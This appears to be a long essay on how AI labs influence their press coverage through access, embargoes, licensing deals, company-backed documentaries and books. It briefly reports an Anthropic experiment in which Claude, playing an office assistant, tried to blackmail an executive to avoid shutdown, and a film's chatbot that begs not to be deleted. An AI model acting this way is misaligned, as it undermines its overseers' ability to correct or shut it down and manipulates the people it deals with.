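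American news organisations had worked from inside the Pentagon for decades, with desks there since the 1970s, and their reporters could walk unescorted through much of the building. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *The New York Times Company v. Department of Defense* (2026) that this mattered because reporters could talk to officials without advance approval. They could ask questions before and after briefings, and might get a story from running into a senior general at the coffee shop.

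Under the October rules, the department could declare a reporter a security risk and withdraw their badge for "soliciting" information that officials had no authority to release, even if it was unclassified. A public appeal to military staff for tips could count as soliciting. Reporters had to sign a statement that they had read and understood the policy. Singh (2026), in *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for journalists*, reports that only one of the 56 outlets in the Pentagon Press Association agreed to sign. Reporters at the others, including Fox News, handed in their badges.

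The department soon announced a new press corps. Many of its members had expressed support for the administration or said they did not plan to report critically on the Pentagon. One of them, the podcaster Tim Pool, said his company was "not an investigative news organization". Replacing reporters is a cruder way to influence coverage than persuading them to soften their stories.

The Times sued in December. The government's lawyers argued that the rules kept people who posed a security risk from having broad access to military headquarters (Kunzelman, 2026, *Judge sides with New York Times in challenge to Pentagon policy*). The Times's lawyers replied that such open-ended power could lead reporters to censor themselves even if officials never used it. The repeated-exchange model predicts a similar effect on a reporter who merely suspects that a lab would retaliate. On 20 March 2026, Judge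 Paul Friedman of the district court ruled for the newspaper, holding that the rules were too vague and discriminated by viewpoint, and that their real purpose was to weed out disfavoured journalists.

The next working day, the department closed the reporters' workspace and barred reporters from the building unless they had an official escort and an invitation to a press conference or interview. Friedman blocked these rules too, but in April a divided appeals court panel let the escort requirement stay in force during the appeal. The district court later explained that the panel's majority thought the requirement probably fell outside Friedman's first order, and did not decide whether it was lawful. The panel also noted that the requirement served important security interests, according to *Federal judge* (2026), by RCFP, a press-freedom group that had backed the Times in court. On 30 June,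 Friedman blocked the requirement again in a second lawsuit. On 16 July, the appeals court restored it by two votes to one, as CBS News reports in *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters* (2026). The majority thought a rule applying to all reporters was probably not harsh enough to count as illegal retaliation. The appeal continued after the ruling.

The outlets that refused to sign have continued to report on the military. Two of the most embarrassing stories about the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had appeared earlier in 2025 and concerned plans for air strikes in Yemen that he had shared in private group chats. The first depended little on access to the Pentagon, since officials had added the editor of The Atlantic to the chat by mistake. But reporters lost the chance to press officials face to face. At one briefing during the war with Iran, described by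 Columbia Journalism Review, an NBC reporter on a visitor's pass shouted a question about how long the operation might last. Hegseth called it a "gotcha-type question" and did not answer it.

When 55 of 56 outlets refused the Pentagon's conditions, they removed the usual worry that a rival would accept them and get the story. Collective refusal has worked elsewhere. In 2017, Disney barred Los Angeles Times critics from advance screenings after the paper investigated its business dealings in the city of Anaheim. Other critics boycotted the screenings in support, and Disney, which needed their reviews, gave way within days. The Pentagon had friendlier outlets ready to take the empty places, so the refusal alone did not change its policy. An AI lab would probably fall somewhere between the two, because it wants coverage in major newspapers but can also speak to its customers directly.

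The reporters' success in court is less transferable to AI companies. American constitutional rights to free speech and due process restrain the government, but they do not oblige a private company to admit a reporter or to explain why it has stopped answering one. The same rights helped in another dispute with the government in October 2026, when a judge blocked the White House from withdrawing press passes from three outlets, finding that it had likely violated both rights, as CBS News reports in *Judge blocks Trump's White House ban targeting CNN, MS NOW and Politico* (2026).

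### Critics on the earnings call

The best measurements of how companies treat critics come from finance. Stock analysts study companies for investors, and they want to talk to managers for the same reasons reporters do. They also publish ratings such as "buy" and "sell", so researchers can date each criticism and check what happened next.

Managers choose whose questions to take on their companies' quarterly conference calls. William Mayew, in *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts During Earnings Conference Calls* (2008), found that analysts who rated a company more favourably were more likely to get a turn. A poor rating reduced that chance less for prestigious analysts, which fits the idea that critics are safer when the company needs them.

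Mayew's result might partly reflect interest, since an analyst who likes a company may try harder to ask a question. *Casting Conference Calls* (2020), by Lauren Cohen, Dong Lou and Christopher Malloy, found that companies that called mostly on optimistic analysts tended to do worse afterwards. There would be no particular reason for bad news to follow if managers had merely been choosing people they knew. Listeners heard real questions and answers, but from a group that managers had picked when they had most reason to avoid hard questions.

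In *Sociopolitical Dynamics in Relations Between Top Managers and Security Analysts* (2008), James Westphal and Michael Clement drew on surveys of executives and analysts. They found that executives did personal and professional favours for analysts, such as taking their calls, and withdrew them from analysts who downgraded the company. Analysts who had heard of a colleague losing access in this way were less likely to issue a downgrade themselves. This is evidence that punishing one critic can quieten others, which Hao's case cannot show.

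Westphal and David Deephouse found a similar pattern among business journalists in *Avoiding Bad Press* (2011). Chief executives courted journalists who wrote kindly about them and retaliated against those who did not, and more favourable coverage followed. These estimates are probably too low, because surveys rely on people to admit behaviour that reflects badly on them. Applying the estimates to AI reporting requires a further inference. An analyst who covers one industry for twenty years has more to lose from being cut off than a general reporter who writes about OpenAI twice a year, and may behave more like the small group of reporters who cover AI labs full time.

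### Inside the labs, and around them

Anthropic has let in several reporters since Hao's profile of OpenAI and, judging by the published work, the visits went more smoothly. Steven Levy wrote a long profile of the company for WIRED in 2025. In November that year, television's *60 Minutes* interviewed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and filmed its staff. Gideon Lewis-Kraus published *What Is Claude? Anthropic Doesn't Know, Either* in The New Yorker in February 2026.

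The public learned a good deal from these reports. They introduced the researchers who try to work out what happens inside Claude, Anthropic's model, and described some of its failures. In one experiment, Claude played an office assistant in an invented company and tried to blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. In another, it did a poor job of running a small shop in Anthropic's office. When Anderson Cooper asked Amodei on *60 Minutes* who had elected him and Altman to make such large decisions for society, Amodei answered that no one had.

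But Anthropic had already published both experiments. The visits did more to bring them to a much larger audience and show the people behind them than to reveal unfavorable facts that the company had not chosen to release. The blackmail experiment may also advertise the lab's abilities, even though it is bad news.

Less flattering facts about Anthropic came out by other routes. In June 2025, a federal judge described in a ruling how the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. The next month, WIRED obtained a message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states and acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators. Reporters can't fairly be blamed for not finding these things during a visit, but someone who had read only the reports from inside would have had a different idea of the company's troubles.

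The New Yorker's other large AI story of 2026, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, investigated whether people could trust Sam Altman. It relied on internal documents and interviews with former colleagues, not on access granted by a company. The documents included memos that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had compiled before the board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023. The memos, which no press office would have shown a reporter, accused Altman of a pattern of lying.

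This method has its own selection bias. People who have left a company, especially after a quarrel, are freer to talk than people who are content there, so an investigation that relies on them may exaggerate the company's faults. The method also works better for reporting on conduct than on technology. Former colleagues can describe what an executive told the board, but someone who left two years ago can't describe the newest unreleased model. An investigation of Altman and a visit to Anthropic's laboratories therefore cover different risks.

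Reporters can reasonably defend accepting access, because some things are visible only from inside and a company's critics are often wrong about how it works. Embedded reporters in Iraq made the same case. Many of them thought embedding gave readers a more complete picture of combat than they got in other recent American wars, and Lindner's figures support this for coverage of soldiers. Access also lets a reporter put an accusation to the person accused and watch the response. If sceptical reporters stay away on principle, the company may fill the room with people who won't ask hard questions, as the Pentagon did.

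Hao's profile supports this defence, because it needed both the visit and the outside sources. The visit gave Hao the founders' account of OpenAI's ideals to compare with what other people said about how it worked. A newsroom can also divide the risk by having one reporter cover a lab's launches while another, who doesn't need its goodwill, investigates it. A freelancer or a small outlet with one AI reporter can't do this. Book writers face the same choice between cooperation and independence over a longer period.

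The defence would be easier to accept if articles routinely told readers what the reporter had agreed to. Newsrooms could easily add a sentence saying that a press officer attended every interview, or that the company had to approve quotations, but few regularly do.

### When the lab is also a customer, an owner or a complainant

A newsroom can need money from a lab as well as access. Since 2023, OpenAI has signed agreements to use articles from many publishers, including the Associated Press, Axel Springer, the Financial Times, News Corp, The Atlantic, Vox Media and Condé Nast, which owns The New Yorker. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported that News Corp's deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's technology. Publishers short of advertising revenue have good reason to want such deals renewed.

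Publishers usually answer that their business staff make these deals and have no say over the news. Some coverage supports this. The Atlantic ran *A Devil's Bargain With OpenAI*, a critical article about its own agreement, within days of announcing it, and The New Yorker published its investigation of Altman while its owner had a deal with OpenAI. The worry is that deals could influence less visible choices, such as which of two equally good ideas an editor assigns. A publisher suing a lab has the opposite conflict of interest. The New York Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles, discloses the lawsuit when it covers them.

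Research on advertising shows that the worry is reasonable, and that newsrooms differ. *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (2006), by Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz, found that investment funds' past advertising predicted which funds three personal-finance magazines recommended, but did not predict recommendations in The New York Times or The Wall Street Journal. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (2021), by Graham Beattie, Ruben Durante and colleagues, found that newspapers gave less coverage to car safety recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more. Recalls are a helpful comparison for AI because covering them also means reporting a danger from a company that may be paying the newspaper.

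A lab can also buy an outlet that covers it. In April 2026, OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily online talk show about technology whose guests include many of the industry's leading executives. The hosts now work for a company they cover, and executives at rival companies must decide whether to be interviewed on a competitor's programme. OpenAI said the hosts would still choose their guests and make their own editorial decisions. That promise may well be sincere, and the show was already friendly to the industry, so it had limited room to become friendlier. Because the sale is public, viewers can at least take the ownership into account.

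OpenAI complained to NBC News that a reporter's post had funding from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that pays for journalists to work in established newsrooms. Tarbell's donors include critics of the labs, among them the Future of Life Institute, which organised a well-known call in 2023 to pause the training of the most powerful models.

OpenAI has a point. A donor who wants the public to worry about AI can get more stories about its dangers by paying for more AI reporters, without changing what any of them writes. In the selection formula, that money would raise the chance that an adverse matter reaches the public but not the chance that a reassuring one does. Readers also deserve to know who pays a reporter, for the same reason they deserve to know about a licensing deal.

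Tarbell says its donors have no say in what its fellows cover, and the newsroom still edits and publishes the work. If a story is wrong, OpenAI can dispute it publicly, as it could any other. A private complaint about who pays the reporter puts pressure on the newsroom instead, and may make an editor hesitate over the next story whether or not the complaint has merit. OpenAI has itself funded journalism, including $5 million in 2023 to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news. It would presumably deny that this money taints the newsrooms that received it.

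Nobody seems to have published a study that links any of these ties to how newsrooms cover the labs. A researcher could study licensing deals the way Beattie and colleagues studied car advertising. Most of the deals have public dates, and several large publishers have not signed one, so the researcher could count stories about a lab's failures before and after each deal and compare the change with the trend at those publishers. This would miss stories that editors at both kinds of publisher never assigned, but it would show whether the money led the two groups to cover the labs differently.

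## Documentary films and books made with a company's cooperation

A newspaper reporter can still write about a lab that refuses to talk by using other people's accounts. A documentary filmmaker who wants to show the inside of a lab needs its permission to film there, sometimes for years, and then needs more permissions before anyone can see the film.

### What a filmmaker has to negotiate

People who appear on camera normally sign release forms that let the filmmaker use their image and words. Seitz (2026) notes in *Deepfaking Sam Altman AI Film Review* that even the lawyers who advise the director on screen presumably signed them. A worried engineer can talk to a newspaper anonymously, but would find that much harder in a film, and would probably not sign a release without the employer's consent.

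The filmmaker also has to settle who owns the footage and who has final cut, the right to decide which version audiences see. A subject may have no say, may see the film early and point out errors, or may be able to demand changes. Distributors usually want insurance against legal claims such as defamation, so a film that a company might sue over can be hard to release even if the company never sees it in advance.

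Losing access halfway through filming could ruin a documentary by leaving its story incomplete. After the last day of shooting, the filmmaker has much less to lose by offending the company. A company that wants influence after that point needs a contract that gives it ownership of the footage or the right to approve the cut.

The director Adam Bhala Lough thinks documentary subjects have learned to ask for control. In *‘Deepfaking Sam Altman’ Director Adam Bhala Lough*, an interview with anlen and Cizek, Lough partly blamed *The Carter*, Lough's own unsparing 2008 documentary about the rapper Lil Wayne. Since then, Lough said, almost no musicians have let a filmmaker they don't know film them without "full control over the material". Lough added that celebrities now approach filmmakers more often but want the same control. This is one director's impression, mainly of musicians and athletes,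 and is weak evidence of how often technology companies get such terms.

### A film that Google paid for

*The Thinking Game* (2024), a documentary about Google DeepMind and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, grew out of a request from Hassabis. In 2016 he wanted a camera crew to record a match in Seoul between AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and the champion Lee Sedol. Gary Krieg, a producer then at Google Creative Lab, told Ain't It Cool News (*The Thinking Game Streams this Friday*) that the lab chose the director Greg Kohs because Kohs had worked for it before and "was a trusted filmmaker". This led to an earlier documentary, *AlphaGo* (2017), and Kohs and Krieg kept filming afterward.

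DeepMind let the filmmakers go anywhere in the building, as long as they did not tell one research team what another was doing. The Express Tribune's *Inside the AI lab that made history* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, dates the filming to 2018–2024 and adds that Google paid for the film and kept the copyright. Copyright normally lets its owner decide where a film is shown. After a festival premiere and a paid release, Google released the whole film free on DeepMind's YouTube channel on 25 November 2025. By mid-January it had nearly 300 million views, although YouTube's count does not show how many people watched to the end.

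Neither account says whether Google or DeepMind could order changes to the cut. The film's warmth might come from the company's influence, or from the filmmakers having spent years with people they liked. Hassabis advised them early on to focus on why DeepMind was doing the work, not how, and Krieg liked this idea as a storyteller. The advice is sensible for anyone explaining protein science to the public, but a lab's reasons for its work are also usually more appealing than its security practices or test failures.

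*The Thinking Game* follows Hassabis from his childhood as a chess prodigy to AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins and won him a share of a Nobel Prize. The filmmakers did not know while filming that AlphaFold would succeed, and Kohs recalled filming more head-scratching than anything else. The Film Collaborative's synopsis mentions the "crushing weight of disappointment" after research setbacks, but it does not discuss harm to people outside the lab.

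The Express Tribune calls *The Thinking Game* "undeniably flattering" but rejects the charge that it is an advertisement, because it shows doubts and personalities that the public rarely sees. Among the critics quoted on Rotten Tomatoes, Rich Cline praised the film's clear account of machine learning, and Victoria Luxford warned that it would not calm fears about people misusing AI. Even if these reviews are right, Google paid for a film about one of its AI lab's most widely admired achievements.

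### Three chief executives, and two who stayed away

The team behind *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026), co-directed by Charlie Tyrell and Daniel Roher, who had won an Oscar for *Navalny*, had to win access to several companies. According to SHOOTonline's *Oscar Winners Team In Bid To Make The Definitive AI Documentary* (2026), the producer Ted Tremper emailed more than 80 leaders in the field in 2023 and got six replies. After many off-the-record conversations, those six people helped the filmmakers reach the chief executives. The team spoke to about 140 people in advance and filmed more than 40, as Silverstein (2026) reports in *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*.

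Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all gave interviews for *The AI Doc*. Elon Musk of xAI agreed and then stopped replying, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta never took part. Focus Features released the film in cinemas, but in their published interviews the makers do not say who financed it or what, if anything, they promised the chief executives. Sundance Collab's *Producers Diane Becker and Ted Tremper on Making THE AI DOC* advertised a later online talk as covering editorial independence with "high-stakes" participants, but it gives no terms either.

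The executives' interviews for *The AI Doc* came late, which affected the film's structure. The editor Davis Coombe told Art of the Cut that the original plan may have been to spread the executives through the film. By the time they sat down, getting them "felt like such a coup" that the editors saved them for the end, one of the most prominent places in the film. Coombe also thought that viewers would keep watching to hear their answers.

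*The AI Doc* includes frightening material even though three lab heads, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, gave interviews for it. Silverstein mentions suicides linked to ChatGPT, deepfake abuse, lost jobs and the environmental harm from data centres, and some interviewees warn that AI could end humanity. Of the four films compared here, *The AI Doc* seems to cover the widest range of risks.

Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* objects that the film barely examines the forces driving AI companies, not that it neglects AI's dangers. It also notes that Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher who sees "techno-fascism" in Silicon Valley, appears only briefly. ScreenAnarchy's *The AI Doc* calls the film a must-see. Its reviewer concedes that the both-sides approach can look noncommittal, but thinks it reflects real uncertainty about where AI is heading.

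Roher was tougher on the executives outside the film. In Toronto Life's *Sam Altman is extraordinarily good at acting human*, he called Altman's views on the release of AI "insufficient" and compared the chief executives to "mean girls gossiping in the cafeteria". Any agreement he made with them therefore did not prevent harsh criticism after the film was finished. Roher may have had to interview the executives more gently to get them to take part, but he was also an expectant father making a film about his own anxiety, and may have wanted to ask different questions from an investigative reporter's.

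Executives also have a fair reason to worry about how filmmakers edit their words. The editors told Art of the Cut that they had to "franken-bite" people quite a bit, joining pieces of an answer into a smoother one. Many shots of Roher reacting come from other moments in the interviews. The editors did this to make a dense subject easier to follow, and nobody in these accounts complained of misrepresentation. Still, an interviewee who asks to check the edited answers for accuracy is not necessarily trying to hide something.

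### Films made without the company

The director Lough had promised studios an interview with Sam Altman. For months, Altman did not answer Lough's calls, texts or emails, and when Lough went to OpenAI's offices, someone apparently escorted the director off the grounds, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *A filmmaker deepfaked Sam Altman for his movie about AI*. Lough instead went to India and hired a specialist to build a talking imitation of Altman. *Deepfaking Sam Altman*, which premiered in 2025 and reached cinemas in January 2026, is about Lough's relationship with this "Sam Bot".

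After the refusal, Lough made the film about a bot imitating Altman instead, and admitted to learning little or nothing about the man himself. Lawyers warned Lough that the imitation might violate Altman's right of publicity, which protects people against commercial use of their likeness. Lough relied on the law protecting parody, and on telling viewers openly that the figure was fake, but eventually gave up the bot because the producers were worried about the legal risk.

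According to SXSW, the production company Hartbeat made *Deepfaking Sam Altman* with Vox Media Studios and Lough. Vox Media had a licensing deal with OpenAI but still backed the film, which made fun of OpenAI's chief executive.

The main risk the film shows is manipulation. The bot befriends Lough's young son and begs Lough not to delete it. This is weak evidence about OpenAI's products, because Lough told Pearlman (2026), in *An Interview with (the Real) Adam Bhala Lough*, that the bot's maker had instructed it to be friendly. The film also shows little of what happens inside OpenAI. Lyles Movie Files' *Deepfaking Sam Altman review (2025)* (2025) calls the film "fascinating", while Seitz found much of it contrived, including Lough's anguish over deleting the bot.

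Valerie Veatch directed *Ghost in the Machine* (2026) without seeking the labs' cooperation, although the film began with a form of access. OpenAI had admitted Veatch to an early programme for artists trying out Sora, its video generator. Veatch noticed that Sora produced racial stereotypes and sexualised images of women without being asked to, and reported this to the company. Veatch told anlen and Cizek, in *Valerie Veatch Connects AI and Eugenics in ‘Ghost in the Machine’*, that OpenAI did not seem to care. Veatch then made the film from archive footage and nearly forty Zoom interviews with scholars, computer scientists and activists.

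Veatch paid for almost all of *Ghost in the Machine*, apart from a small grant towards the archive footage, and blamed the film's subject for the lack of other backers. Veatch argues that critical films about technology struggle for money because technology companies now own "all" the distributors, and that meeting the technical standards of Netflix or HBO costs at least $1 million. Both points are plausible, though "all" is an exaggeration. Focus Features is not a technology company, and the public broadcaster PBS showed the film in its *Independent Lens* series in September 2026. ITVS's *"Ghost in the Machine," a Gripping and Urgently Relevant Investigative Documentary* (2026) lists the MacArthur and Ford foundations among the funders of the series. Both foundations have also funded Gebru's research institute, so critics of AI do have some funders.

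Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine* covers biased data, the low-paid workers who label it, data centres, and the links Veatch draws between the idea of machine intelligence and eugenics. Engadget's *Sundance doc 'Ghost in the Machine' draws a damning line* notes that the film leaves no room for AI's possible benefits. It also leaves little room for the dangers that evaluators such as METR study, because Veatch regards superintelligence as pseudoscience. Viewers would learn a good deal about people whom *The Thinking Game* seems to leave out, but not why some engineers at the labs are frightened of their own models.

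Reviewers again disagreed. TheWrap's *‘Ghost in the Machine’ Review* (2026) called the film radical and necessary. InSession Film's *‘Ghost in the Machine’ is Already Behind the Times* (2026) respected the research but gave the film a D+, finding it overloaded with explanation and already out of date.

### Books about Hassabis and Altman

An author can depend on a company as heavily as a filmmaker does, but can more easily work without its cooperation. A book doesn't require filming inside the building, and it can describe a meeting from the accounts of three unnamed people. Lough's film lost its main character when Altman ignored him, but an author can still write the biography of a chief executive who doesn't respond.

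Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) had the most cooperation of the three best-known recent books. According to AI Book Review, Mallaby "negotiated deep access" to Hassabis and DeepMind in November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, the think tank where Mallaby works, reports more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis. Penguin, the publisher, says Mallaby also interviewed detractors and rivals. None of these accounts says whether Hassabis could read or correct the manuscript.

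Mallaby's book is admiring, but it includes episodes that a company would not choose to advertise. *The Infinity Machine* (2026), on tianpan.co, lists a chapter on DeepMind's use of British hospital data. In 2017, the UK's data protection regulator found that a London hospital trust had broken the law in the way it gave DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients. The synopsis of *The Thinking Game* does not mention this. *Book review*, on the forum LessWrong, calls the book a very good history of DeepMind and credits it with documenting some of Hassabis's less attractive sides.

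The other two books came out on the same day in May 2025. Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal wrote *The Optimist* after more than 250 interviews, including hours with Altman. Karen Hao wrote *Empire of AI* without the cooperation of Altman or OpenAI, which had shut her out after the 2020 profile. She drew on about 300 interviews, many of them with current and former OpenAI employees.

Cooperation did not keep unflattering facts out of Hagey's book. It reports that Altman told OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved three features of GPT-4, but a board member found that it had approved only one. Hao also covers the struggle over Altman's leadership, but follows AI's effects on people outside the company, including workers in Kenya who filtered disturbing text and Chileans who opposed a data centre because of the water it would use. Hagey has more on Altman's childhood, family and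 investors.

In late 2025, after the writer Andy Masley challenged figures in Hao's independently reported book, Hao acknowledged that a unit error had greatly exaggerated the water use of one planned data centre in Chile. A cooperating company might have caught the error before publication, which is the best argument for letting subjects check facts without giving them control over the text.

### Who chose whom

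These works, from Google's film to Hao's book, tend to be more critical the less the companies cooperated, but the pattern is loose. *The AI Doc* covers more dangers than *Deepfaking Sam Altman*, which had no cooperation at all. Even a perfect correlation would not show that cooperation softens criticism, because labs pick people they expect to treat them fairly, and those people pick subjects that interest them. Hassabis turned to Kohs after Kohs had already worked for Google. Veatch might have made an equally angry film with access to every lab in California. Kohs also did much of the filming before ChatGPT made AI an everyday worry, so a film shot a few years later under the same contract might have dwelt more on the dangers.

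Hagey's book shows that a chief executive's cooperation does not always keep out damaging facts, and Hao's shows that a company's refusal does not always prevent a detailed account. The seven works can't show how often either happens, because the projects that would matter most to such a count may never have been released. *Deepfaking Sam Altman* exists only because Lough found an unusual way to continue after Altman failed to reply. A director with less money or more cautious lawyers would probably have dropped the project, and the public would never have heard of it.

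## Embargoes and early access to new models

Most people hear about a new model on the day the lab launches it. Many reporters have their articles ready by then because the lab gave them information early under an embargo.

Science reporters have worked under embargoes for about a century. Suppose a journal plans to publish a paper on Wednesday afternoon. The previous Friday, it sends reporters the paper, a press release and the researchers' contact details. A reporter interviews an author on Monday, and on Tuesday calls an outside expert, who also promises to keep the paper secret. The article is finished before the embargo lifts, and it appears within minutes of everyone else's. The journalist Charles Seife describes the resulting weekly rhythm in Scientific American's *How the FDA Manipulates the Media* (2016). Stories from Nature, for example, tend to appear on Wednesdays, and stories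 from Science on Thursdays.

Reporters asked for embargoes in the 1920s and had to persuade scientists to accept them. They reasoned that they would make fewer mistakes if they weren't racing one another. Physics World's *Mind the hack* describes a case in which the website NASA Watch broke an embargo on a NASA discovery a little over a week early, and the journal Science rushed the research online to clear up stories of "varying degrees of accuracy". An embargo can also help small newsrooms, because a reporter working alone gets the same few days as a large team.

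This last benefit disappears if the source briefs only the reporters it favours. In January 2016, the California Institute of Technology gave a dozen reporters early access to evidence for a possible ninth planet. Pallab Ghosh of the BBC complained that the other reporters, working to news deadlines, could not speak to the researchers, find independent views or properly digest the paper.

In *Embargoed Science*, a WNYC Studios radio interview about his 2006 book of the same name, Kiernan objected more broadly that embargoes steer reporters towards several "eureka moments" a week and away from sceptical stories about how science works, including fraud. Reporters follow perhaps 30 or 40 of the thousands of journals, mostly those with embargoes. Leifert (2002), in *Who Broke the Embargo?*, similarly said that journals without embargoes have to compete for space that embargoed journals get automatically.

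Embargoes and early access can steer coverage even when no journal blocks a critical story. A press release, an advance copy and a willing interviewee make one story much easier to write than another, and editors don't want to miss a story their rivals have. A reporter who spends a week preparing for a model launch may have no time to check whether the lab kept the promises it made at its previous launch.

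### The wording of the press release

The document that comes with an early briefing can also shape what reporters write. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the research papers behind them and 668 related news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went beyond the research paper.

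| Type of exaggeration | Share of news stories with it when the press release had it | Share when the press release did not |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% |
| Claims that one thing causes another, based on a correlation | 81% | 18% |
| Claims about people, based on studies of animals, cells or simulations | 86% | 10% |

This does not prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration, because everyone may be tempted to overstate some findings. But exaggerated releases were not significantly more likely to get coverage, and Sumner and colleagues found no sign that caveats made reporters less likely to cover a study. Press offices could apparently be more careful without losing much coverage. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, which examined medical news for German doctors, cites earlier work in which newspapers similarly mentioned a treatment's harms more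 often when the press release did.

### When reporters may not call anyone

Under an ordinary embargo, a reporter can ask outside experts for comment before publishing. A "close-hold" embargo forbids this. Seife used freedom-of-information requests to document how the US Food and Drug Administration imposed this kind of embargo on reporters.

The agency tried the practice openly in January 2011. After health journalists objected, it adopted a policy that let reporters show embargoed material to outsiders who agreed to keep it secret. But it continued to hold close-hold briefings, including one in April 2014 about new rules for electronic cigarettes.

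In the days before that briefing, Clara Ritger of the National Journal asked when the rules would appear. The press office knew the date but replied that it couldn't speculate, while it was inviting reporters from more than a dozen large news organisations. NPR's reporter said that her editors were uncomfortable about not being able to seek reaction and asked for some leeway. When the agency refused, she accepted the terms.

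The briefing began a little after noon on Wednesday 23 April. By 2:30 p.m., officials had apparently heard that a reporter was trying to arrange an interview with a member of Congress for after the embargo ended. Within half an hour, an FDA official emailed all the reporters, warning that anyone who broke the terms would lose future briefings. When the embargo lifted on Thursday, the first Associated Press story quoted two FDA officials and nobody else. The reporter added outside comments later that day, but readers still got little sense that the tobacco industry disliked the rules and that anti-smoking groups thought them far too weak.

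Only The New York Times told readers about the condition, in a single sentence. The FDA official then wrote to the paper's reporter, "I thought we had a better working relationship than this", and the reporter apologised. This is a petty example of the repeated exchange between reporter and source, since the agency objected to the disclosure of its terms, not to criticism of its rules.

The FDA said that embargoes give reporters time to write accurately about complex matters. This is the usual argument for embargoes, but it doesn't explain why reporters couldn't use that time to call an expert. According to MercatorNet's *Manipulating science news*, a departing FDA press chief later said the agency would stop using close-hold embargoes.

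Limiting whom reporters can consult can do harm even when the source doesn't mean to deceive anyone. In 2014, the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics let a dozen reporters prepare early stories about apparent signals of gravitational waves from the beginning of the universe. The reporters could speak only to scientists who had already seen the papers, and the centre's list of those scientists included theorists but no experimentalists. An experimentalist might have noticed that the team had detected cosmic dust. Michael Lemonick, who covered the story for Time, said, "I felt like a fool, in retrospect."

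Reporters can refuse such terms and make their calls after the embargo lifts, but they will publish a few hours late. Yong (2009) reported in *Does science journalism falter or flourish under embargo?* that Kiernan called embargoes "velvet handcuffs" in a 2009 debate and urged journalists to walk away from them altogether.

### Launch day for a model

No close-hold agreement between an AI lab and reporters seems to have become public. That is weak evidence that none exists, because Seife obtained the FDA's emails through freedom-of-information laws, which do not cover a private company's files.

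A lab can shape early coverage without an embargo, because it usually publishes its announcement, test scores and system card together, and the system card can run to more than a hundred pages. Reporters can call any expert, but an expert who has not used the model can only comment on the lab's documents. For example, the programmer and widely read commentator Simon Willison published *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) on the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. He worked from the announcement and system card, and wrote that restricting the model "sounds necessary to me". His opinion was reasonable, but almost all the evidence for it came from Anthropic.

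Labs also give selected commentators access to some models days or weeks before release. The terms are seldom public, but Willison has disclosed many of his on his website. Companies including OpenAI and Anthropic often invite him to preview products under an embargo or NDA, sometimes with free credits. He does not accept payment for what he writes, but OpenAI once paid him for his time at a GPT-5 preview that it filmed. He says OpenAI asked for no control over his writing apart from the embargo.

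The US Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides list early access to a product as a connection that endorsers may need to disclose if readers would not expect it. The guides are about advertising, so they would apply more clearly to a video that a lab sponsors than to an ordinary review. Readers also would not learn from such a disclosure whom the lab left out. On launch day, they see impressions only from people the lab invited. If the lab prefers enthusiasts, the reviews can be flattering overall even when each one is honest, as the selection formula describes.

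When outsiders can get a model, later tests can quickly change the impression its launch created. In April 2025, Meta launched Llama 4 and advertised a second-place ranking on LMArena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. The announcement said that an experimental version tuned for conversation had earned the ranking. Within a week, LMArena had added the version that the public could download, which ranked 32nd.

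### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic claimed that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting such flaws. The public could not download the model, but Anthropic gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. It also offered up to $100 million in free use.

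In April, the people best able to check the claims were Anthropic's chosen partners. Some had used the model for several weeks, and Anthropic included their accounts in its announcement. The partners knew their own software and had good reason to want its flaws fixed. But they were also getting free use of the model, and several, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, had invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so.

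They had also signed agreements with confidentiality terms. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*, citing The Wall Street Journal, describes the terms as Anthropic's requirement. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in teiss' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* said that partners had asked for them, which is believable, since few companies want outsiders to know about their unfixed flaws. In May, Anthropic told partners they could share their findings, including with the public and the media, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

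Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details, because describing a flaw before it is fixed could help criminals. For many of the flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text has not changed since April. Readers can also count the codes whose documents never appear. They cannot tell from the codes whether a flaw is serious, or how many unimpressive results Anthropic left out.

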